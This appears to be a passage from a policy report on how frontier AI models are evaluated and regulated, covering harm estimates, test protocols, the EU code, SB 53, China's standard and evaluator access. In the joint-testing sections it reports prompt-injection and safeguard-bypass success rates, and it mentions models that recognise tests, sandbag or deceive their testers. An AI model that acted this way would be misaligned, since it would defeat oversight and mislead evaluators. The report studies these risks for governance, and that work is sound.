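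$$\Delta E[H] = N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0$$

The subscript 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks values without it. The total is the sum of the results for each type of attack. An invented case with one type of attack shows how it works.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Probability of success | 1% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes per year | 10 | 18 |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $5 million |
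| Expected harm per year | $50 million | $90 million |

AI adds $40 million a year. If the model only increased the number of attempts, it would add $10 million, and if it only raised the success rate, it would add $25 million. The remaining $5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A cyber range can provide some evidence about the success rate, but not about how many more people will try.

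The range score also can't be used directly as the real-world success rate, because it is only a proxy for success in real crime. Using 40% in the example would give 480 successes and $2.4 billion in expected harm, about 27 times the figure in the table.

The next step is to apply the release multiplier, which can change the added harm even though the model and its test score stay the same. The $40 million estimate is for a model released through a public interface, where the multiplier is 1. If the company admits only vetted customers and this cuts exposure to a fifth, the multiplier is 0.2 and the added harm is $8 million. If the company lets anyone download the model, and users strip out its safeguards and build it into attack software, the multiplier might be 3 and the added harm $120 million.

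The multiplier has to apply to the added harm, not the total. Multiplying the full $90 million by 0.2 would give $18 million, less than the $50 million that criminals would have caused without AI. The paper's formula is a little ambiguous about this, since "AI-enabled harm" could mean either the added harm or the total.

The paper's own estimate for cybercrime is much larger. It starts from about $500 billion a year in global damage without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, so the choice of starting point alone can change the answer about thirtyfold. In the paper's illustrative calculation, putting a model at the level of Mythos Preview on a public interface adds about $68 billion in damage a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a company would need to cut exposure to roughly 1.5% of what public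 access allows.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that these figures have little support. They chose the release multipliers themselves, without a source, and fitted the numbers for each type of attack so that the total would match $500 billion. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled out three quarters of that harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion. They are most confident that public access adds more than $1 billion a year, which holds for any starting figure in the confidence interval.

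### Annual losses and single incidents

These annual totals are not directly comparable with the $1 billion in the state laws, because the laws concern damage from a single incident and the formula gives an average over a whole year of incidents. The $68 billion total is therefore not necessarily over the legal line, nor is the invented $40 million necessarily under it. Anterola and colleagues recognise this and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Most of their $68 billion comes from many small crimes, none of which would approach a catastrophe alone.

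Two models could each add an average of $40 million a year in costs. One might lead to eight extra break-ins a year that cost $5 million each. The other might create a 2% chance each year of a single attack that costs $2 billion. Only the second model poses a risk of the size SB 53 describes, and the annual average does not show this difference.

A comparison with the law needs the chance of a very large incident. If $q$ is the share of successful attacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage, the expected number of such incidents per year is

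$$N \times P \times q$$

If $q$ is 1 in 10,000 in the invented case, the expected number of billion-dollar incidents rises from 0.001 a year without AI to 0.0018 with it, or from about one every 1,000 years to one every 556. This is at least the right kind of quantity, but it depends almost entirely on $q$, which the cyber range does not measure. A regulator would still have to decide whether an extra 0.08 percentage points of annual risk is "material".

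Someone also has to decide what counts as one incident. If a model ran an automated campaign against 1,000 companies and each lost $1.5 million, the losses would total $1.5 billion. The developer might call that 1,000 incidents, and a prosecutor might call it one. The statutory definition has no rule for counting incidents.

### More harmful than what?

Added harm also depends on the baseline it is measured against. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical threats, which reappears as Tier 2 in its legal framework, compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, progress by other companies cannot make a dangerous model look harmless.

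Companies may also compare a model with what people can already get from a competitor. In the invented case, suppose a competitor's model has already raised expected harm from $50 million to $85 million, and the new model would raise it to $90 million. The new model adds $40 million compared with no AI, but only $5 million compared with what is already available.

The second figure is a fair measure only of how much harm one more model would add. If criminals can already get nearly the same help elsewhere, keeping that model off the market prevents little harm. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it reasons that its own release probably adds little if a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards. Under its previous policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models regardless of what competitors did. It now makes a related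 argument, that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Every company can make the same argument. If eight companies in turn each add $5 million, each release looks minor, but together they add the full $40 million. The first company to release a poorly protected model also makes other companies' models look safer by comparison. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds mainly to prevent this kind of race to the bottom. The state laws partly guard against it by not counting a rival's chatbot as an existing source of dangerous information.

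The EU code also allows a comparison with another model, but on stricter terms. A signatory can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The reference model must generally have gone through the code's risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory must also know a good deal about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has. A company usually knows enough about its own earlier models, but rarely about a competitor's.

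If the new model qualifies, some duties become lighter. For example, METR notes that the signatory does not have to engage an external evaluator. The code's rule works almost in the opposite direction from Google DeepMind's. A badly protected rival model would reduce the marginal risk in Google DeepMind's assessment, but it would not count as a safe reference under the code. If the invented model scored 4 of 10, the company could plausibly call it similarly safe with respect to cyber offence if its previous model had also scored 4 and had passed a full assessment, but would find that hard if the previous model had scored 0.

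### Why the method gives no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to produce a number. Investigators have decades of data on cybercrime but almost none on sophisticated biological attacks, which are very rare. Experts can estimate how often people attempt such attacks, how often the attempts succeed and how many people would die, but they can't check those estimates against past attacks.

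The authors divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_6$$

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well and a 1% chance of getting through the other five stages together, which makes the overall chance 0.5%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall chance to 1%. To raise it much further, AI would have to help with physical work and hands-on laboratory skill.

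This may be less reassuring than it sounds. An attacker who can choose between several ways to get materials only needs one to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. The paper also cites work on AI systems that help design gene-editing experiments or guide people through laboratory tasks. None of that work demonstrated a complete weapon, but it suggests the practical barriers are weakening.

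The available tests cover these stages unevenly. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts, but this test covers only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trial, in which people write plans with or without a model's help, comes closest to testing the whole process. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's signal level of 2. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model that recognised the trial as a test might also have deliberately underperformed.

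The scenarios in the paper are also larger than the incidents the state laws cover. They involve mass casualties, in some cases worse than COVID-19, while the laws apply to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A threshold set for the paper's scenarios could miss attacks that the laws would treat as catastrophic. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", which may narrow that gap in its framework.

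Companies have therefore had to judge biological risk without a reliable estimate of expected harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it treated the model as meeting the High threshold for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model did.

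## How the test protocol changes what a score shows

In autumn 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same set of school maths problems. Their first accuracy figures differed by more than five percentage points. As the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains, the teams compared code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's figure rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. Under a law with a 90% pass mark, this change would have moved Singapore's result from a fail to a pass.

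A test protocol is the full set of procedures behind a score, from the wording of the prompts to the rule for counting successes. Protocols can also differ without anyone making a mistake. The three institutes gave the same model a reading test that included unanswerable questions, this time deliberately using different prompts. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The other two teams used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 in Singapore, where the team added four worked examples, and 73.3 in the UK. All three scores are correct, but the US score is closer to the best the model can do.

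The pilot was the first of three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The later two provide much of the available evidence on how protocol choices affect scores.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | 14, for general knowledge |
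| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Whether answers to risky prompts were safe | 10 |
| Third, mid-2025 | Four models, not named | Whether agents resisted fraud and leaks; how well agents could hack | 9, for fraud and leaks |

### Prompts and tools

The hacking part of the third exercise tested how protocols affect scores. The UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The AI Office, which receives model reports under the EU code, therefore has first-hand experience of these problems. According to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two open models attempted each of 119 capture-the-flag tasks from two benchmarks ten times, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting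 at a time.

Most changes made little difference. When the institutes told the stronger model to reason in steps, its average on the easier benchmark, Intercode, fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, but prompts had no significant effect in the overall analysis. Removing a tool had no significant effect either, because the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line after losing their Python tool. But on Intercode, losing that tool raised one model's token use 13-fold and the other's 120-fold, so the loss might have mattered much more under a tighter budget.

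The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. The same model averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, a set of professional-level tasks. Both are capture-the-flag tests, so a report that gave only a "capture-the-flag score" could be describing either.

Prompts mattered on the pilot's reading test but hardly at all on these hacking tasks, so testers can't assume an effect from one test will carry over to another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to refine prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The invented cyber test has only one simulated network, so testers who refined their prompts on it would have no unused network left for the final test.

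### Compute and number of tries

In the third exercise, the stronger model used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the budget to 5 million tokens barely changed the success rate. Both models' gains had already become small before 1 million tokens. In the logs, the stronger model restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of all its attempts, which may explain why more tokens helped so little.

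This is weak evidence about leading models. A larger budget might help a model that keeps making progress, but not one that gets stuck early. The International Network refers testers to UK research that reported higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger budgets. It also cautions that extra reasoning helps more in some fields than in others.

More attempts at each task mainly make the average more precise. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, but their averages covered dozens of tasks. The invented test has only one task, so ten runs still leave a range of 17% to 69%.

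### Safeguards

The second joint exercise varied how strongly the prompts challenged the models' safeguards, although the institutes designed none of the exercises to compare a model with and without them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Against prompts written to defeat the safeguards, the rate fell to about 50% for at least one of the models in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. "Safeguards on" can therefore describe quite different tests, and the network's guide calls for testers to record which methods they used to get past the safeguards and what happened.

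Safeguards also seem to work less well when a model can act. In the third exercise, agents with simulated tools faced tasks such as committing fraud or handling private information. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The best result in any language, 57%, was lower than the result for the worst category in the second exercise, where the models only answered questions. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

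An agent can appear safe because it lacks the skill to complete a harmful task. The agents often failed for technical reasons, which made it hard for Seah and colleagues to tell how the agents' safety behaviour would hold up as their abilities improved. If an agent tries to transfer stolen money but calls the wrong tool, the transfer fails because of the agent's error, not a safeguard. The invented model's result of 0 of 10 is ambiguous in the same way, unless the logs show that it refused.

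### Language

Japan's institute found one of the largest effects of language in the second exercise. It tested prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override the model's original ones, for example to make a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's balance. The attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The rates for the other model were 33% and 23%.

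English was not always safer. On privacy, the two models' rates of acceptable answers were about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in each model's best language. The third exercise found no consistent pattern across languages.

Some differences between languages come from translation. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound harmless. But translation and grading probably don't explain most of the gap. When an English response and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, the models had given genuinely different answers more than 80% of the time.

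A company that tested only in English could therefore report an attack success rate of 26% for a model that fails much more often in Japanese. The EU has 24 official languages, so an English-only test of safeguards would be weak evidence of how well they will work there.

### The grader

Many evaluations use another AI model as the judge, because people can't read thousands of answers quickly. In the second exercise, people and an AI judge graded the same 400 Japanese answers from one model. The judge marked 41 answers unacceptable, while people marked 81, including all 41 that the judge had marked. The share of acceptable answers was therefore about 90% under the judge's grading and about 80% under people's.

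The judge often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Agents were even harder to grade. In the third exercise, one judge disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. When an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people counted it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

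A fixed correction would not solve this, because the judges were usually more lenient than people but both were stricter in Mandarin. Carro and colleagues recommend against using a judge from the same model family as the model under test, since models may favour output like their own. Human grades are not perfectly stable either, as annotators in the second exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. They could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made the two sets of grades more alike.

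The invented cyber test mostly avoids the problem, because a program can check whether the model completed all 32 steps.

### The rule for counting success

The third exercise's logs also show how much the counting rule can affect a score. On 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks, the weaker model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. All 45 count as solved if one success is enough, but none do if the model has to succeed every time. The same runs therefore produce scores 57 percentage points apart under the two rules. For the stronger model, the gap is 49 points.

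The right rule depends on the risk. A criminal who can try repeatedly may need only one success, whereas a company that relies on a model to block attacks needs it to work nearly every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.4$, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 99%. The hypothetical model's 4 successes in 10 attempts give an average success rate of 40%, and they show that it can complete the attack but does not always do so.

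Testers also have to decide how to handle broken tasks. One Intercode prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend excluding results affected by such mistakes. Otherwise, a typing error in the prompt can lower a model's score.

### Models that recognise tests and benchmarks that wear out

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven English cases in which agents seemed aware of the simulation. One agent invented personal data to apply for a US social security number, then described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. An agent like that might refuse the same request in real life, so the test would make it look more dangerous than it is. A model could also hide its abilities during a test, which would make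 it look safer than it is. The International Network advises testers to report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but a model may recognise one without writing anything about it.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Once every leading model gets nearly all the questions right, the scores no longer separate them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score as

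$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is the model's true quality, $\xi$ is systematic bias, $\epsilon$ is random error and $B$ is the benchmark's validity. Leaked questions are one source of bias, because a model may have memorised the answers. If $B$ falls by half, the random part of the error doubles. In their account, a question reveals most when its difficulty is close to what the best current models can manage, so a fixed set of questions loses value as models advance. This is a theoretical model and its authors did not measure how quickly $B$ falls. But they point to earlier work on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models passed human performance within 18 months of its release.

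The institutes acknowledged that the pilot's maths test was probably already in this state. Getting similar scores (96.2% and 96.4%) on an easy test is not much evidence that two institutes would agree on a hard one.

Saturation limits comparisons between models more than it limits threshold checks. If every new model completes the 32-step attack in all ten runs, the test still shows that each can do it, but no longer shows which is the most dangerous. A law or company policy with a higher threshold would need a harder test.

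### Methods under the EU code and SB 53

The evaluation appendix of the EU code requires tests to be reproducible as well as internally and externally valid. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is hard to achieve. In the pilot, three expert teams had to share their code before their maths results matched.

The appendix also sets a standard for elicitation. Signatories must minimise the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that it deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The code suggests adjusting the computing budget and tools, improving prompts and training the model further. The effort must at least match what realistic attackers could manage. The code does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark, so companies still have many choices, but they must be able to defend them.

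California's SB 53 lets each developer choose its test method but requires it to follow its own framework. The framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Companies may therefore draw on documents such as NIST's draft guide on benchmark evaluations, but the law does not make any particular guide binding.

Suppose one developer tests its model with standard prompts and a budget of 1 million tokens, while another trains its model for the task and allows 10 million. Both could comply with SB 53 if each followed its own framework. Under the EU code, the first developer would have to show that realistic attackers could not get much better performance from the model than its testers did.

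### China's question banks

China has a far more specific protocol in its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) provides an English translation. The standard is recommended, as the "T" indicates, but it supports the filing process that public AI services go through. CSET questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

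The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 types of risk, such as inciting subversion of state power or discrimination. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal and harmful content, and it must answer all others. According to a Tech Jacks Solutions guide to the standard, companies need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When testers sample 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

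A sample of 300 questions distinguishes fairly well between models with similar refusal rates. A model that would refuse 97% of such questions in the long run has about a 98% chance of reaching the 95% mark, while one that would refuse 93% has about a 10% chance. Ten runs of the invented cyber test would distinguish two models much less reliably.

The result depends heavily on which questions the test uses. The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix known problems. But if the final assessment used the same questions, a high pass rate could partly reflect memorised answers, which would make it a poor guide to how the model handles new questions.

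The standard also defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any further processing. The 90% requirement therefore applies with the model's trained refusals in place but without filters that clean up its answers afterwards. Neither of the invented model's two conditions quite matches this.

### Why a pass in China says little about capability

The Chinese protocol measures how often a model gives unacceptable answers and whether it refuses the right questions. A capability test measures what the model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. A model can get any combination of results on the two.

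| | Rarely completes the cyberattack | Often completes the cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the Chinese test | A weak chatbot that avoids prohibited content | A capable model with well-trained refusals |
| Fails the Chinese test | A weak chatbot that often produces prohibited content | A capable model with poor control over its answers |

The invented model could easily belong in the top right. Suppose 970 of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable, and the model refuses 290 of 300 dangerous questions and only 6 of 300 ordinary ones. It then passes every part of the Chinese test. If one of the dangerous questions asked how to break into a company's network, the refusal counted in the model's favour but did not show whether it could carry out the attack. Without safeguards, the model still completes the attack in 4 of 10 runs.

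A low capability score doesn't guarantee a pass in China either. A small model might get no further than the first step of the attack and still produce discriminatory text in a fifth of its answers. A US evaluator concerned with cyberattacks might find this model uninteresting, but it would fail China's 90% requirement.

The two protocols also allow different numbers of failures. A Chinese company can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. In a test of catastrophic capability, a single complete attack may be enough to require more safeguards.

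### The invented result with ten times the compute

The regimes would use the invented model's two scores differently, and they would not all have a reason to ask for a larger test.

| Regime | Score it asks for | Whether it would call for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Both: 4 of 10 for capability, 0 of 10 as evidence about safeguards | Yes, if realistic attackers could afford it |
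| California | Whichever the company's framework calls for | Only if the framework does |
| US federal government and UK | Neither by law; testers and the company agree on a test | Depends on the agreement |
| China | Neither; the standard uses its own questions | No |

New York and Illinois will largely follow the Californian approach once their duties take effect.

Testers could use the extra compute for longer runs. Suppose the model without safeguards then completes the attack in 8 of 10 runs instead of 4. Even an increase this large could easily be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17. The logs of the six original failures would help testers judge whether it was. If those runs ran out of tokens while the model was still making progress, the larger budget probably helped. If the model had been repeating itself without making progress, as the stronger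 model in the third exercise often did, luck is a likelier explanation.

They could instead keep the runs short and make 100 attempts in each condition. This would narrow the range around the 40% success rate, but would hardly change the conclusion that the model can complete the attack. It could do much more to change how readers interpret the zero successes with safeguards on. If the model's true success rate with safeguards on were 3%, it would fail ten times in a row about 74% of the time, but an attacker with 100 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. These figures hold only if the tries are independent and nobody notices the earlier failures. A company that blocks suspicious accounts could cut the risk considerably.

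UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute that testers with limited resources should first establish what decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. An EU signatory that already treats 4 of 10 as proof of a dangerous capability would gain little from a more precise capability score, and would do better to use the extra compute for attempts to get past the safeguards.

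## Who runs the test, with what access and authority

Suppose a company reports that its model completed a simulated network attack in 0 of 10 runs with safeguards on. A regulator could know the full test protocol and still have to trust the company about how many times it ran the test. If the model's true success rate were 10%, a company that ran three sets of ten would have about a 72% chance of getting at least one set with no successes, and it could publish only that set.

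Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose four levels of assurance for outside checks, place the best current practice at the first level, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest.

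A result's legal weight also depends on the tester's authority. Some testers work for a body that can fine a company or keep its model off the market. Others can only publish their findings, and sometimes only part of them.

### A Commission evaluation, step by step

The European Commission can test a model under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, whether or not the company agrees. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure.

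If the invented model were on sale in the EU and the AI Office doubted the company's result of 0 of 10, the office would need a legal ground to evaluate the model. One ground is to check whether the company complies with the Act, if the documents the office has already requested are not enough. The other is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Either way, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, which could settle the matter if the company's logs showed ten flat refusals.

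If doubts remain, the Commission can adopt a decision requesting access. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines, and the decision must specify the technical means of access. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, which matters for a 32-step attack because a slow one could use up the testers' time.

The access testers need depends on the aim of the evaluation. An ordinary programming interface might be enough to repeat the runs with safeguards on, but testers would need a version without safeguards to repeat the 4 of 10 result. The regulation lets testers access source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure, and inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They can have any level of access that the company's own employees have. In comments on a draft of the regulation, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy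 group, said that the depth of access affects both the rigour of an evaluation and other people's confidence in it.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the testers' prompts might work out which tasks they were using and train the model to refuse them. With the company's logging off, the Commission has to keep careful records itself, because the company may later dispute the result.

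The Commission can have outside experts run the tests, and it may well need them. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a list it drew up after an open call, or use a procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with the company under test or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months.

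A contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. Several of the most experienced evaluators work with developers, including Apollo Research, METR and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which all reached agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. If the Commission wanted one of them to test a model in the summer of 2027, it would have to weigh that agreement even if the model came from a different company. The company whose model is being tested can also object to the choice of expert.

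If the Commission's testers confirm that the model completes the attack without safeguards, the Commission would still have to connect that result to a breach of the Act, for example by showing that the company knew about the capability and did too little about the risk. If the case is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, a prima facie finding is enough, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The Commission can then order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

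A fine takes longer. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file. They could challenge the grading, the realism of the network or the small number of runs. A result that survives such challenges carries more weight than one nobody could contest.

The Commission probably could not demand access to a model before its release, which is a large gap in its power to test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, like the research exclusion in Article 2(8), leaves out models still in development before release. Until then, the Commission would probably have to rely on what the company reported.

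### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Companies that sign the EU code normally have to bring in independent external evaluators, whom they choose themselves. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days for testing and calls for access to model versions with few safeguards. Its elicitation standard also applies to them. With that access, they could try to reproduce both parts of the invented result.

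The evaluator's score then becomes part of the company's case to the AI Office. The score can make the model report more convincing, but the evaluator has no power over the company. The AI Office can discount the score if it doubts the evaluator's competence or independence.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where its AI Office presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they test for, skill in running evaluations, and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. Financial independence is hard to define when the developer pays for the test, and Brundage and colleagues want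 the field to explore other ways of paying auditors. The scoring system would not amount to formal accreditation, which might one day help an evaluator's results gain acceptance abroad.

The code's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models can remove even this check. If the invented model qualified because its predecessor had also scored 4 of 10, the new score might reach the AI Office without outside evaluation. This saves effort on small updates, but two scores of 4 of 10 are weak evidence that the models are alike, since each score is consistent with a wide range of true success rates.

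### What an Illinois audit covers

Starting in 2028, annual audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will check whether a large developer has complied with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks. The audit report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the company's thresholds are strict enough.

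A clean audit under the Illinois law does not certify that a model is safe. Suppose the law covers both Company A and Company B, which released their models without an outside check of the safeguards. The auditor should report a material deviation at Company A, because it had promised the check. Company B could receive a clean audit because its framework did not require the check, even though its model is just as capable.

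The audit still matters because it checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman observed that California and New York had no clear mechanism yet for verifying this. The audit also covers the Illinois ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that its model could not carry out network attacks while its files contained the 4 of 10 result, the auditor would have good reason to object, unless the company could show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

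The auditor needs to see the company's files to find such a conflict. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

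Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

### Governments that have to ask

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US federal testing body, can only test what companies agree to share. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was in much the same position in 2026. It gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on 3 September. Access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 took far longer. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and 30 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission in May to secure access for ENISA. Anthropic agreed in principle in June to let the agency test it, but testing began only in September.

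The Next Web presented these tests as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work and credited Article 55. Article 55 sets out duties for companies, while Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access. The Next Web also described the arrangement with Anthropic as voluntary, so the two cases show little about how quickly the Commission could get access using its legal powers.

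Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. The configuration could matter as much as the delay, because tests on a version with strong safeguards would not show what the model can do without them.

Governments can also influence each other's access. On 11 October 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute before release, but had since reversed this decision. Representatives of the president, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account ran in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the story rests on the Telegraph's reporting alone. Such a request may have no legal force, but the UK institute has no legal right to a model either, so it could do nothing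 if the companies complied.

Suppose the request still stood when the invented model was a month from release, and the developer let CAISI test it. CAISI would know about the 4 of 10 result but could not stop the release. The UK institute would have to wait until the model was public, unless the Americans chose to share their findings. The AI Office would receive the company's own account in the model report, but it probably could not demand access to check that account until the model went on sale. The AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers, could therefore be among the last to obtain its own result.

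### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model shortly before release misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can cause serious harm inside the company developing it long before customers can use it. Many risks also depend on the monitoring and procedures around a model, which outsiders can't see through an API. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

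Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but the company can require redactions.

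METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside readers could not judge whether METR had picked the right one.

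METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside reviewer without access to private data would have found it hard to dispute the company's judgement in this way.

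OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise called the pilot much more restrictive.

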